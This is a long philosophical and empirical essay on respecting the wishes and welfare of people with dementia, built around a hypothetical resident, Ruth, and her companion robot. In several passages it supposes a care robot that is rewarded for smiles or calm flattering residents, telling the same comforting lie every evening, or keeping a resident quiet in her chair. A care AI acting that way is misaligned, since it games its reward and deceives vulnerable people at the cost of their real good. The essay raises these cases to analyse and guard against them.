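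In her entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska divides Dworkin's account of autonomy into the ability to have convictions and the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease often damages the second while leaving much of the first intact. A patient may still believe that helping others is good but have such poor short-term memory that she can't work out how to help anyone. Dworkin would say that she can no longer govern herself. Jaworska thinks that the patient's conviction still has authority and that carers should help her act on it, perhaps just by asking her to lay the tables.

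Jaworska would therefore let a surrogate set aside even a wish to refuse life-prolonging treatment if the patient no longer holds the values behind it. She imagines a woman who prized her independence above everything and didn't want doctors to prolong her life with Alzheimer's. In the moderate stage, the woman no longer cares about independence, but she loves her family and wants to be with them. One objection is that her earlier values were richer and better thought out. But we normally let a man of seventy run his own life even if he reasoned better at forty.

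The view also doesn't require carers to do whatever someone asks. Jaworska discusses a person with dementia who badly wants a new truck but doesn't see that buying it would threaten his grandchildren's financial security, which he also cares about. His helpers should try to talk him out of it. If they fail, they can refuse because he still cares about his grandchildren's security.

Ruth's smiles at the pop songs are good evidence that she likes them, but they don't show everything she cares about now. She might also wince at a wrong note or get cross when people talk over a record. If she does, she still holds some of the values she had as a music teacher, and following her present preferences could mean siding with her daughter.

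### Margo, and a man who no longer speaks

Firlik's description of Margo leaves open whether she valued anything in this sense. She may have enjoyed painting only in the way people enjoy a warm bath. To find out, her carers would have to notice whether she was proud of the pictures, or upset when someone spoiled one. If she was, Jaworska's argument gives her present interests authority, and since she must be alive to pursue them, it favours treating the curable illness. If she only enjoyed herself, the argument doesn't give her present interests that authority.

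Seana Shiffrin, another of Dworkin's critics, would protect Margo in either case. She thinks a central point of autonomy is that people control their own experiences through their own choices, and Margo does this whenever she chooses to paint. Dworkin's defenders can answer that choosing what to do next matters far less than a conviction about how one's life should go. That answer is reasonable for the document Margo signed, but it has little force when she is deciding whether to paint before lunch, because no conviction of hers is at stake.

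Walter, another invented resident, has severe dementia. He doesn't speak or recognise his son, but he turns his head from the spoon when he has had enough and pulls his arm away from cold hands. It would be hard to find values in this behaviour. In later work, Jaworska argues that even a patient who can no longer value anything may have an interest in staying alive that outweighs an earlier wish to die, because a period of dementia at the end does only limited damage to a successful life. That argument concerns how much Walter's interests matter and doesn't show that he has authority over the decision. He does keep the kind of authority Shiffrin describes, over what happens to his body in the next few minutes.

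### Article 12 and the best interpretation

Human rights law supports a similar position without relying on a theory of valuing. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to exercise them, for instance by signing a contract, while mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, holds in *General comment No. 1 (2014)* that poor mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity.

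This conflicts directly with the test in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The Committee objects to testing whether people can understand and weigh information, because authorities apply such tests in a discriminatory way and because the tests rest on the presumption that the inner workings of the mind can be measured. It also wants states to abolish substitute decision-making, including decisions based on a person's objective best interests. The 2014 text defined such regimes by three features joined with "and". The United Nations (2018) corrected this to "or", so a regime with any one of them now meets the definition. Many countries still have guardianship, and in 2025 the Committee criticised Finland for the number of disabled people under guardianship there (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

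When nobody can establish what a person wants, even after serious efforts, decision-makers should rely on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of best interests. With Walter, they would ask what his gestures, habits and past remarks suggest he wants, rather than what they think is good for him. The Committee offers little guidance on how to do this. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, criticises readers who take "best" to mean simply "true". The difference matters when a person's wishes conflict, because an interpreter may describe them all accurately and still have to choose which to follow.

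Article 12 can support a person's earlier wishes as well as her present ones. The Committee regards advance planning as a form of support and says that the person should decide when her directive takes effect. If Ruth had written that nobody was to play her pop music once she moved into a care home, staff would have reasons under the general comment both to obey the note and to follow her present wishes, but the comment doesn't explain which should prevail.

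### Helping someone decide

In supported decision-making, someone helps a person with the steps she finds difficult, but the decision remains hers. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* (Largent, Morain and Karlawish, 2026), a guide for researchers, describes a relative who takes notes or helps to weigh the pros and cons of joining a study. People who can decide only with such help have what the guide calls marginal capacity. It reports that memory and organisational aids can improve the ability of people with mild dementia to consent to an early-phase Alzheimer's trial. The arrangement can also be more formal. In a project described in the University of Pennsylvania's *Improving decision-making support for people with Alzheimer's and related dementias*, the person and someone she trusts draw up an agreement about where she wants help and what kind.

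A proxy might give the same answer as a supporter, that Ruth wants Schubert, without having learned it from Ruth. If the care assistant asks Ruth's daughter what her mother would like to hear, the daughter answers from her own memory. A supporter would play Ruth a few seconds of each record, put the two sleeves in front of her, wait, and perhaps ask again with the sleeves swapped.

English practice mostly treats support as a way to help people meet the legal standard of capacity. Craigie, Alley and colleagues (2025) found this approach in most of the 40 guidance documents they reviewed in *Support for decision-making guidance in England*. If the support fails, someone else decides, whereas the Committee would take the failure to show that the person needs more support. Craigie and colleagues also discuss an Australian proposal that places support and substitution on a spectrum, so that a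 decision made by someone else can still count as supported if it centres on the person's stated or perceived wishes. Describing Walter's case this way is better than pretending he makes the decision himself.

There is little evidence yet that supported decision-making changes everyday care in dementia. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *SOCAV* describes a study that trained home-care nurses to support daily decisions, but it had no comparison group because all 85 participants received the programme. *Project DECIDE II*, a 2025 protocol, describes a randomised trial, but its main outcomes are valid advance-planning documents and the burden on proxies. Researchers also find it easier to hear from relatives than from people with dementia. The advisory groups in Sussman, Ma and colleagues' *Priorities for supported decision-making with persons with dementia identified by lived experts* (2025) included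 eight family members and three people with dementia.

### What people with dementia say matters

*Priorities and Preferences of People Living with Dementia or Cognitive Impairment* (Wehrmann, Michalowsky and colleagues, 2021) reviews 44 studies that asked people with dementia or milder impairment directly about their priorities. In several of the studies, more than 86% wanted doctors to tell them their diagnosis. People wanted a say in when, what and how much they ate, and their tastes varied widely. They also wanted activities with a purpose and, near the end of life, family close by.

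Participants also ranked their caregivers' quality of life as their highest priority, and cared more about not being a burden than about their own level of functioning. This supports Jaworska, because a woman who worries about her daughter's life is concerned with more than her own comfort. However, the studies could include only people able to answer, and a wish not to be a burden may partly be an adaptation to dependence. Some participants preferred to leave decisions to their caregivers, and a caregiver who insisted that they decide for themselves would also be overriding a present preference.

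Mass General Brigham's planned trial, *An Intervention to Reduce Discrepancy in Everyday Preferences*, would use stated priorities to change everyday care. A person with dementia rates how much various kinds of social contact matter to her, and her care partner separately predicts her ratings. A clinician goes through the differences with them. The person then chooses up to three preferences that matter most and up to three disagreements that her partner most needs to know about, and the pair take home a one-page record. They repeat the ratings after four and eight weeks.

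The idea came from the team's earlier finding that wider disagreement about social preferences was associated with more symptoms, such as agitation and depression, over time. That association can't show which causes which, since agitation may also make a person harder to understand. According to its registry entry, the trial is due to begin enrolment in a month. It is planned to include 20 pairs, with no control group, and it excludes care home residents. The care partners will also rate the symptoms just after taking part in the discussion meant to reduce them. The trial can therefore test whether the method is practical, but it can't establish that the method makes people calmer.

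### Consent, assent and dissent

Consent is informed, voluntary agreement by someone with capacity for the decision. Assent is agreement by someone without that capacity. The definition of assent used in *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* covers both spoken agreement and "a nonverbal indication of willingness to cooperate". Dissent is refusal, which may also be nonverbal. *A Tale of Two Capacities* describes research guidelines under which a representative consents for the participant, but researchers should also seek the participant's assent and respect any dissent, including physical signs of distress.

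Turning away counts as an expressed preference because refusing something takes much less understanding than consenting to it. Walter can't weigh the benefits of a blood test, but he can still want the hand off his arm. Gestures may also be his only remaining way to communicate, and the Committee insists that unconventional communication must not stop anyone from getting support. Ruth's dependence on her carers weakens the evidence from her acceptance but strengthens the evidence from her refusal, since she refuses at the risk of losing company or annoying them.

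Carers can easily miss or override these signals. *Nurturing Attentiveness*, an observation study of personal care in advanced dementia, describes a family carer trying to clean someone's teeth. The person let go of the toothbrush twice and said "I don't want to" twice, but also showed signs of impatient agreement, such as telling the carer to be quick. The carer went ahead. The person shouted and, after two minutes, walked out with uncleaned teeth. Such struggles were uncommon in the study, but they also occurred in care homes.

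Researchers have written rules for how to respond to dissent. In the Swedish study of person transfers (such as helping someone move from bed to chair), the researchers asked for assent close to each video recording and left a person out if they were unsure what she was expressing. *Electroconvulsive therapy for the acute management of severe agitation in dementia (ECT-AD)*, a trial protocol, excludes anyone who meaningfully dissents at the start. The threshold is higher once treatment begins, when persistent resistance or refusal on three consecutive treatment days counts as withdrawal. Before that threshold is reached, staff may try to calm a patient who resists, so someone could refuse twice and remain in the trial.

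The UK Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on confinement gives weight to both a person's acceptance and her objection. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, explain that for her acceptance to count, she needs only a basic understanding of her living arrangements and some way of showing whether she is happy with them. If she objects, confinement will usually deprive her of liberty. Her compliance counts for less if she is taking sedatives that could suppress objections, and nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt about her attitude.

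Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. They worry that if contentment counts as consent, the person loses the independent checks that come with a deprivation of liberty. In one of its examples, the court judged that a young woman known as MEG was happy in her placement even though she had outbursts, took tranquillisers and sometimes had to be physically restrained. The court found that the medication had not stopped her from forming a view, but her case shows how much may depend on who decides that someone is content.

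### Changing, harmful and unreadable wishes

Present wishes fluctuate. Ruth may want Schubert in the morning and pop by four o'clock, and critics ask which is her preference. For music, both can be, because playing one now doesn't rule out the other later. But if she sells her flat, she can't reverse the decision when her mood changes. Supporters of the present-self view can require steadier wishes for choices that are harder to undo. They can also ask her at the time of day when she thinks best. Largent and colleagues advise researchers to consider avoiding late afternoons and evenings for this reason.

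Some present choices cause harm. The Committee defends a right to take risks and make mistakes, and carers often don't respect that right enough. Alzheimers NZ's *Risk, rights, and supported decision-making in dementia support* reports a review which found that risk assessments too often leave out the person with dementia. In Jaworska's truck example, carers may overrule a wish that threatens something the person values. Neither approach fully settles what to do when a resident refuses antibiotics because the tablets taste bitter. Staff can offer a syrup, wait an hour or send in the nurse she likes, and this will often be enough. If it isn't and the infection is dangerous, treating her over her objection puts her welfare ahead of her choice, and it's more honest to admit this than to describe the treatment as her real will.

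Another worry is that, for severely impaired people, "best interpretation" is really just substitute decision-making. The person interpreting Walter's gestures has considerable power, and he can't correct her. The reply is that she must at least point to something he did or said, and other people can dispute her reading of it. When there is nothing to point to, as with a patient who shows neither contentment nor distress, present wishes give no guidance, and surrogates must turn to the person's earlier wishes or welfare.

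### Ruth's robot

On this view, an AI system should treat the person as its first source of feedback. The robot should try to learn from Ruth's words and behaviour before it uses the assistant's star rating. Ruth's daughter can help interpret what Ruth says and does, for example by explaining that Ruth hums when she is anxious, but the robot shouldn't treat the daughter's own dislike of the songs as feedback.

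Dissent should also stop the action immediately, which ordinary preference learning doesn't guarantee. Suppose the software scores a smile as +1 and a push as −1. If Ruth smiles at a song nine times and pushes the robot away the tenth time, the average is still +0.8, and a system that follows the average will keep singing. The average is useful for deciding what to try tomorrow, but it doesn't justify continuing after she pushes the robot away. A separate stop rule would also work without an estimate of b, which measures how consistent Ruth's choices are. If she pushed the robot by accident, she misses a song, and the robot can offer it again later. But the robot shouldn't keep offering until she gives in, and if she refuses on several days, the staff should take the robot away unless she asks for it.

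The robot should treat silence with more caution, because if Ruth sits quietly through a session, she may be content, sedated or resigned. It should look for some sign of willingness at the start of each session instead of relying on last week's. The robot can also stop without abandoning her care. If she pushes it away when it reminds her to drink, it can go quiet and alert a member of staff, who can bring her a cup of tea.

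## The case for putting welfare before expressed preference

When Ruth pushes the robot away and a carer brings her tea instead, the carer accepts that she doesn't want the robot but still tries to get her to drink. On the welfare view, all her care should work this way, with staff and machines aiming at what is good for Ruth and treating what she says and does as evidence of it. Often the evidence is excellent, since nobody knows better than Ruth whether the tea is too hot. But if her wishes conflict with her good, staff and machines should put her good first.

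### Dresser's reply to Dworkin

In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the law professor Rebecca Dresser defends a version of this view against Dworkin, who would follow Margo's earlier directive even though this would end a life she plainly enjoyed. Dresser argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it.

In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) argues in part that people choose badly for a future they can't picture. She cites research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings, showing that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury would harm their well-being. Many people who become disabled adjust and enjoy life more than outsiders expect, and carers say the same of many people with dementia.

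This undermines only some directives. Margo was wrong about a fact if she signed hers because she expected to be miserable. But Dworkin supposes that she signed it out of a conviction about what made her life good, in which case she made no prediction that could turn out false.

Dresser answers such a conviction with the moral claim that doctors and families owe the patient the protection they owe any disabled person. The patient's life depends on the decision, and she may have forgotten the values behind the document. Dresser's lecture slides, *Advance Care Planning*, describe the danger as potential discrimination against the later self. Dresser wants doctors and families to work out how each option would affect the patient now and to reject those that would be painful or distressing.

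Her argument covers more people than Jaworska's defence of present values, because Walter can still be cold, frightened or comfortable even though he may no longer value anything in Jaworska's sense. The argument also gives staff a reason to treat the resident who refuses antibiotics because they taste bitter, if the infection would make her suffer more than the treatment.

The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* repeats an objection from the legal scholar Nancy Rhoden that attending only to the patient as she is now treats her as though she had never been competent. The objection is serious, but Dresser would limit directives rather than abolish them. If Ruth is equally happy with Schubert and with pop, carers can follow her old taste without making her less happy.

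### Best interests in English law

Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out how a surrogate must work out Ruth's best interests, though it doesn't define them. He must not rely merely on her age, appearance or condition. He must ask whether she is likely to regain capacity, in case the decision can wait, and must encourage her to take part as fully as she can. He must consider her past and present wishes, feelings and values, and anything else she would probably have taken into account, such as her obligations to her family. Where practicable and appropriate, he must also consult her carers and anyone she has named.

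The government's notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describe this as an objective test, in which a carefully considered written statement is likely to carry particular weight. If Ruth had written a page on why background music insults musicians, the staff would have to take it seriously, but they could still decide that the pleasure she gets from the songs matters more.

Even under an "objective" test, the decision-maker can't substitute an average patient for Ruth. In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), a case about treatment for a gravely ill man, the UK Supreme Court rejected the idea that his wishes meant whatever a reasonable patient would think. The purpose of the test, according to the passage quoted by 39 Essex Chambers, is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". The court added that his wishes need not prevail, and that his earlier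 views might have changed under the strain of his illness.

According to the notes, staff needn't consult anyone over every small choice, such as whether to watch television, but they should when a series of minor decisions becomes significant in total. This applies well to a companion robot. Playing one pop song is a minor decision, but playing six months of pop songs in a childish voice, chosen by software a few minutes at a time, probably isn't, even though nobody decided on the whole series.

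Deciding that something, such as a bath, is in Ruth's best interests doesn't let staff impose it by any means they like. They must consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well. They may restrain her only if they reasonably believe it necessary to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to how likely and how serious the harm is.

### Wanting only what is on offer

The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's desire shrinks to fit what he can get, without his choosing or noticing it. Martha Nussbaum used the idea to argue that governments shouldn't judge how poor women are faring by asking whether they are satisfied, since a woman who has never had enough food or schooling may not feel that she lacks them. She would look instead at what people are able to do and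 be, including whether they can stay healthy, play, form attachments and have some control over their surroundings.

Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, applies the idea to old age. He imagines a nursing home where machines lift, bathe and feed the residents and chat with them, and where no outsider has set foot for five years. The residents seem happy, but Sparrow argues that their lives are going badly because they lack recognition (relationships in which others acknowledge them as individuals and valued members of a community) and respect (having their aims count equally with other people's). He also doubts that their consent would settle the matter. If a society spends its money on robots instead of carers' wages, older people may have to choose between a robot and unmet needs. They will choose the robot and mostly come to be content with it.

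A reward model fitted to choices can't correct for this, because it learns only how the available options compare. If Ruth's robot offers her only pop music or silence, it will learn that she prefers pop, but not that she would rather have someone sit down and sing with her.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much adaptation can weaken satisfaction as evidence of good care. Suppose that 90% of residents who receive good care say they are satisfied, and that 75% of those who receive poor care say so too, because they have stopped expecting better. If half of all care is good, a resident's saying she is satisfied raises the chance that her care is good only from 50% to about 55%, while her saying she is dissatisfied lowers it to about 29%. A system that aims at welfare should therefore give more weight to reports of dissatisfaction than to reports of satisfaction.

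This is in some tension with Dresser, who treats adaptation as good news. The philosopher Serene Khader offers a way to distinguish the cases. She worries about a preference only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and might well change if the person had better conditions and a chance to reflect. Suppose Ruth can no longer play the piano and has become content to listen. Nobody can restore her ability to play, and listening does her no harm. But if she has stopped asking for company because nobody came, the staff can send someone to sit with her every day for a few weeks and see whether she starts to look out for the visitor. Dementia makes the result harder to interpret, since she may enjoy every visit without remembering any of them.

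### Comfort that rests on a mistake

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) argue in *In The Hands Of Machines* that a robot that seems to keep Ruth company can harm her even if it makes her happy. Robots can't love anyone, so a person who feels loved by one is mistaken. Most people want to have friends, and merely believing that they have them doesn't satisfy that desire. Sparrow and Sparrow borrow Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that would give us convincing experiences of a better life, and expect most of us to refuse to trade our real lives for it. They conclude that anyone who sets out to comfort Ruth through a false belief treats her as an object to be managed. They accept that some people might enjoy a robot without being fooled, but compare this to having an interesting view from the window.

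Defenders of such robots deny that any deception occurs. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) reports Tom Sorell and Heather Draper's argument that deceiving someone means intentionally giving her a false belief. Paro, a furry robot seal used in dementia care, can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that people can be deceived by accident. Toymakers didn't design baby dolls to fool people with dementia, yet some people who are given the dolls as therapy try to feed them or give up their own beds so the dolls can sleep.

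Sharkey and Sharkey would judge the comfort by its effects, and they don't conclude that it is always wrong. They fear that someone might neglect her friends for the robot, worry about it, or tell it things she wouldn't want others to know. Her family might also visit less because she seems to have company.

Coeckelbergh (2015), in *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, goes further and accepts that even deliberate deception, in small doses, can be part of good care for someone with a cognitive impairment if it improves her life. He thinks the greater danger is disengagement, the loss of contact with the people and things around her. On his account, the same seal could be good for Ruth at a table where four residents pass it round and talk about it, but bad for her if staff leave her alone with it in her bedroom.

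The Sparrows' argument is strongest for people who still care whether their company is real. If Ruth asks the robot whether it missed her, she wants to know whether it did, and "yes" would be false. Walter may stroke a warm seal without believing anything about it. If so, he isn't mistaken about anything, and the seal comforts him much as a blanket would. Sparrow resists this conclusion in his 2015 paper. He thinks human recognition improves the life of someone with severe dementia even if she is unaware of it, though nothing anyone could observe about Walter would confirm that.

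### White lies

Unlike a toy seal, a talking robot can lie. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* cites earlier work in which more than 90% of human carers occasionally lied to the people with dementia they looked after. In a typical case, a widow asks when her husband is coming home, and hearing that he is dead may cause her fresh grief each time. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, ask whether robots that take over care work should tell white lies too.

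*To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone objected to deliberate lying with intent to deceive, but the groups found a "good lie" acceptable in some circumstances. *What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2016) describes a British inquiry whose panel wanted carers to start as close to the truth as they could, and to move towards an untruth only if the truth was causing needless distress. Santa Clara University's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* similarly argues that robots should change the subject or avoid the question before they resort to deception.

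Comforting lies are also convenient for the people who tell them. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* describes early research by Blum, who found that family carers routinely deceived the people they cared for, mainly as a means of informal control. A carer who lies to the widow can at least see how she reacts and answer differently the next day. A robot that scores itself on how quickly residents calm down could come to tell her the same lie every evening, even when she would have liked to talk about her husband's death.

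### Training for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to train language models for their users' long-term well-being. They argue that training a chatbot on which replies people prefer teaches it to please them in the next turn, an approach that works for computer code but poorly for advice about relationships or hard decisions. They ask providers to offer at least one optional mode that puts longer-term results first. Users would choose whether the model simply did what they asked, thought the problem through with them, or challenged them like a coach.

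To find out whether the mode worked, providers would contact willing users days or weeks later and ask about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. In studies, they would add established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

Developers could turn such results into training signals in several ways. The least resource-intensive is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's side. A more resource-intensive way is to train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The most resource-intensive is to compare whole conversations by their eventual results, for instance by preferring those that users regretted less.

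Anderson and colleagues don't discuss dementia, and their measures would need a lot of adapting. Ruth can't regret a conversation she has forgotten, and dementia takes away the overview she would need to answer a questionnaire about her life as a whole. Progress towards goals is an odd measure for someone whose abilities will decline however good her care is. Her carers would have to track things like sleep, weight, pain, agitation and time spent with other people, and compare these with what they would expect at her stage of the illness.

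These results also arrive slowly. If the robot plays 20 songs a day, it collects 140 reactions a week, while the staff may weigh Ruth once. A change of half a kilo is almost no evidence of which song helped, or whether any did. Anderson and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that training tends to drift towards whatever signal is plentiful. In a care home, that signal could well be quietness, which a robot can produce by keeping Ruth in her chair all afternoon.

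### Who defines welfare?

Most objections to the welfare view concern who chooses these measures. A manager may assume that a quiet resident is thriving. A daughter may think pop music is bad for her mother because it is bad for the daughter herself. Disabled people have long experience of professionals who claimed to know what was good for them, which is one reason the UN committee rejects the best-interests standard altogether. Robots make the imbalance of power worse because, as Sparrow himself points out, the engineers and officials who shape them have far more power than the residents who live with them.

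Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by giving users a choice. Users opt in, the model briefly explains any disagreement, and users can overrule it or switch the mode off. This is a good answer for a competent adult, but the people to whom the welfare view has the most to offer are the least able to use the safeguards that make it acceptable. Ruth, for example, may not understand what she is opting into, and she is unlikely to find the setting that turns it off. If her daughter opts in for her, the choice is no longer Ruth's.

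A better reply for Ruth starts from the point that approval is not a neutral alternative. Whoever decides that the robot should maximise smiles has also decided what counts as a good afternoon for her, without having to defend that decision. If the goods are listed openly, her family and an inspector can at least challenge them. Sparrow adds that people's lists of what makes a life go well overlap remarkably. Few would leave out freedom from pain, decent food, sleep and friends.

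Older people could also write the list. Sparrow and Sparrow propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people spends time with experts, including critics of the technology, and then votes. The organisers would have to offer real alternatives, such as more human care or shorter visits from human carers, not just a choice between a robot and nobody. What welfare requires would then depend on the voters' informed preferences, so the two views are closer than they first appear. The poll can't fully represent Ruth, because voters would have to be able to follow the debate.

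The reply works well for goods that nearly everyone accepts, such as sleep. If the songs keep Ruth awake until three in the morning, staff can justify turning them off without a theory of welfare. The reply works less well for dignity. Thoughtful people disagree about whether a bright, childish voice demeans an old woman who smiles at it, and an "objective" verdict may only reflect the taste of whoever gave it. The case for going by her smiles is therefore much stronger for dignity than for sleep.

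### Ignoring approval altogether

A stricter version of the welfare view would forbid such systems from adapting to the person's approval at all. Ruth's robot would still stop when she pushed it away and play a song when she asked for one, but her smiles would never change what it tried next. Staff would set its repertoire in her care plan and review it every month or so, based on her sleep, her appetite and their own observation of her. Anderson and colleagues don't go nearly this far, because they think preference learning is still useful.

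The argument for the rule is mainly about incentives. A robot that is not rewarded for Ruth's smiles has no incentive to flatter her, keep her talking or make her anxious when it leaves. If dependence and adaptation have made her approval weak evidence of good care, ignoring it also loses less information than it would with other users. The rule is also easy to check, whereas it is hard to verify that a system has learned from approval only in harmless ways.

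But the rule would discard good evidence along with bad. People with dementia vary widely in their tastes, and Ruth's smile is better evidence than her weight of whether she likes a song. The staff would also still respond to approval, including from each other and from Ruth's daughter, so the pressure to please might move from the software to the monthly review. And section 4 requires whoever decides for Ruth to consider her present feelings, so somebody would have to collect the evidence the robot didn't use.

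A narrower rule would keep most of the protection. Once people who know Ruth had agreed on several songs that were fine for her, the robot could learn from her smiles which of them to play. It couldn't use her smiles to decide how long to stay, whether to tell her it missed her, or whether she needed a visitor.

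## Can impaired, tired or dependent people give reliable feedback?

Even a robot that only chooses among songs the staff have approved needs Ruth's reactions to learn which songs she prefers. Those reactions can mislead it if they are noisy, meaning that they vary from day to day although her taste hasn't changed. They can also mislead it if they are biased, meaning that something other than her taste, such as the order of the options or a wish to please, pushes them in the same direction every time. Researchers have mostly measured noise in people with dementia, since they only have to ask the same questions twice and compare the answers. This test can miss bias entirely, because a bias may produce the same answer both times.

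### Why repetition cures only noise

Suppose Ruth prefers Schubert but picks it over the pop song only 62% of the time, the rate the Bradley-Terry rule gave for an unsteady chooser. One answer from her is a poor guide, but if staff ask on 25 independent occasions and go with the majority answer, they will be right about 89% of the time.

Suppose a care assistant asks Ruth every afternoon whether she wants tea or coffee. Ruth prefers tea, but 60% of the time she picks whichever drink the assistant named last, and otherwise she picks tea. If the assistant always says "tea or coffee", Ruth will choose tea on only 40% of afternoons. Collecting more answers makes the wrong conclusion more likely. The majority of 25 answers will favour tea about 15% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers only about 2% of the time.

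The assistant has to change how she asks. If she tosses a coin to decide which drink to name first, Ruth will choose tea every time it comes last and 40% of the time when it comes first, or 70% overall. The majority of 25 answers will then be right about 98% of the time. Ruth's habit of choosing the last drink named still makes her preference for tea look weaker than it is, but it no longer favours either drink. If the assistant also writes down the order, she can tell how strong the habit is from the gap between 100% and 40%, which a robot that logs only the choices can't do.

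Tossing a coin works because this bias depends on the order of the options. If Ruth instead picks whatever the assistant seems to want her to have, changing the order doesn't help, and the assistant must hide her own view or let someone else ask.

Repetition also helps less than it appears to when the answers aren't independent. If Ruth has a headache, all 25 answers she gives that afternoon will reflect it. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula in which n answers with a correlation of r between them count as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. With a modest correlation of 0.2, 25 answers in one sitting count as only about four. Asking Ruth one question on each of four days would annoy her much less and be just as useful to the staff.

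### Consistency at different stages of dementia

In a 2001 study, Feinberg and Whitlatch interviewed 51 people with cognitive impairment twice within a week, using parallel versions of the same interview. People who scored between 13 and 26 on the MMSE, a 30-point test of cognition, gave consistent answers about their daily preferences and how involved they were in decisions. They also answered factual questions about themselves accurately. Ruth's score of 14 is near the bottom of that range. However, the participants all lived at home, so they depended on family rather than institutional staff.

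In care homes, researchers have mostly used the Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory (PELI), an interview that asks people how important things from personal care to leisure are to them. To find out how much change is normal, van Haitsma, Abbott and colleagues (2014), in *The consistency of self-reported preferences for everyday living*, gave it to residents and to university students. The students changed their answers too, and there was no significant difference in consistency between the two groups. *The Change in Nursing Home Residents' Preferences Over Time* (2018) covers three months, and Abbott, Rovine and colleagues (2022), in *The stability of nursing home residents ratings of importance*, followed residents for a year. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* is about broader goals of care among frail older people who had recently been acutely ill.

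| Study | People | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and Whitlatch | 51 people living at home; MMSE 13–26 | Within a week | Consistent answers about preferences and choices |
| van Haitsma and colleagues | 37 residents (mean age 82), 50 students (mean age 20) | 5–7 days | 66.1% of answers identical; 86.6% stayed "important" or stayed "not important" |
| *The Change in Nursing Home Residents' Preferences Over Time* | 255 residents of 28 US homes; 72 preferences | 3 months | 59% identical; 82% stayed "important" or stayed "not important" |
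| Abbott and colleagues | 161 residents; 34 leisure preferences | 1 year | For 91% of the preferences, fewer than 20% of residents switched between "important" and "not important" |
| *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* | 54–63 frail older people, depending on the question | 24 weeks | Importance of being comfortable stable in 86%; importance of extending life stable in 61% |

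The higher percentages of matching answers are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because people who call nearly everything important will usually give the same answer twice. If 90% of residents call something important at each interview, 82% of residents will give matching answers even if the two answers are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). In the three-month study, 16 of the 72 preferences were rated important by at least 90% of residents. Items on which residents differ are more informative, because staff can't assume the answer when planning care. For an item that divides residents equally, unrelated answers would match only half the time.

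Reliability also depends on the subject of the question. Van Haitsma and colleagues found steadier answers about personal care than about leisure, so a robot that mainly plays music would be learning from the less steady answers.

The severity of impairment seems to matter less than one might expect, at least up to the moderate stage. Carey, Heid and Van Haitsma (2018), in *Preferences for everyday living*, sorted 255 residents into groups with little or no, mild, and moderate impairment. The groups did not differ significantly in how important they rated their preferences, and the ratings did not change significantly over three months. But this analysis compared group averages, which could stay the same even if music came to matter more to half of a group and less to the other half. When residents of American veterans' homes were interviewed using the same inventory, those with better cognition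 gave more consistent answers.

We can learn little from these studies about people like Walter, who has severe dementia and doesn't speak. Feinberg and Whitlatch's range stopped at 13, and Carey and colleagues' most impaired group had moderate impairment. But Kinchin (2025), in *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline*, argues that health economists give up on self-report far too early, often turning to relatives as soon as someone is diagnosed. She wants them to keep asking the person for as long as possible. She recommends short sessions of perhaps 20 minutes in a quiet room, when the person is at their best, and adding pictures and observation as their speech declines.

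Kinchin's article is a commentary without new data, and some of the figures in it show the limits of her case. The developers of DEMQOL, a quality-of-life interview designed for people with dementia, advise against using the self-report version for people who score below 10 on the MMSE. Studies of a shorter general questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, found that repeated answers from people with moderate to severe dementia had an intraclass correlation below 0.6. This statistic is 1 when everyone's scores stay the same and close to 0 when the first score doesn't predict the second, and many researchers treat 0.6 as the minimum. Kinchin also cites a study called ARMADA as evidence that computerised tools can stay reliable as abilities fluctuate, but that study concerned tests of memory and thinking. Those tests have right answers, and someone could take them reliably yet still struggle to say how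 her week has been.

A low correlation doesn't prove that people were answering carelessly, though. Attention in Lewy body dementia, a common type, can change sharply within hours, and a person who feels well on Monday and wretched on Thursday should give different answers. To tell real changes in people's lives from unreliable answers, researchers would have to ask twice within the same hour or check the answers against something they could observe.

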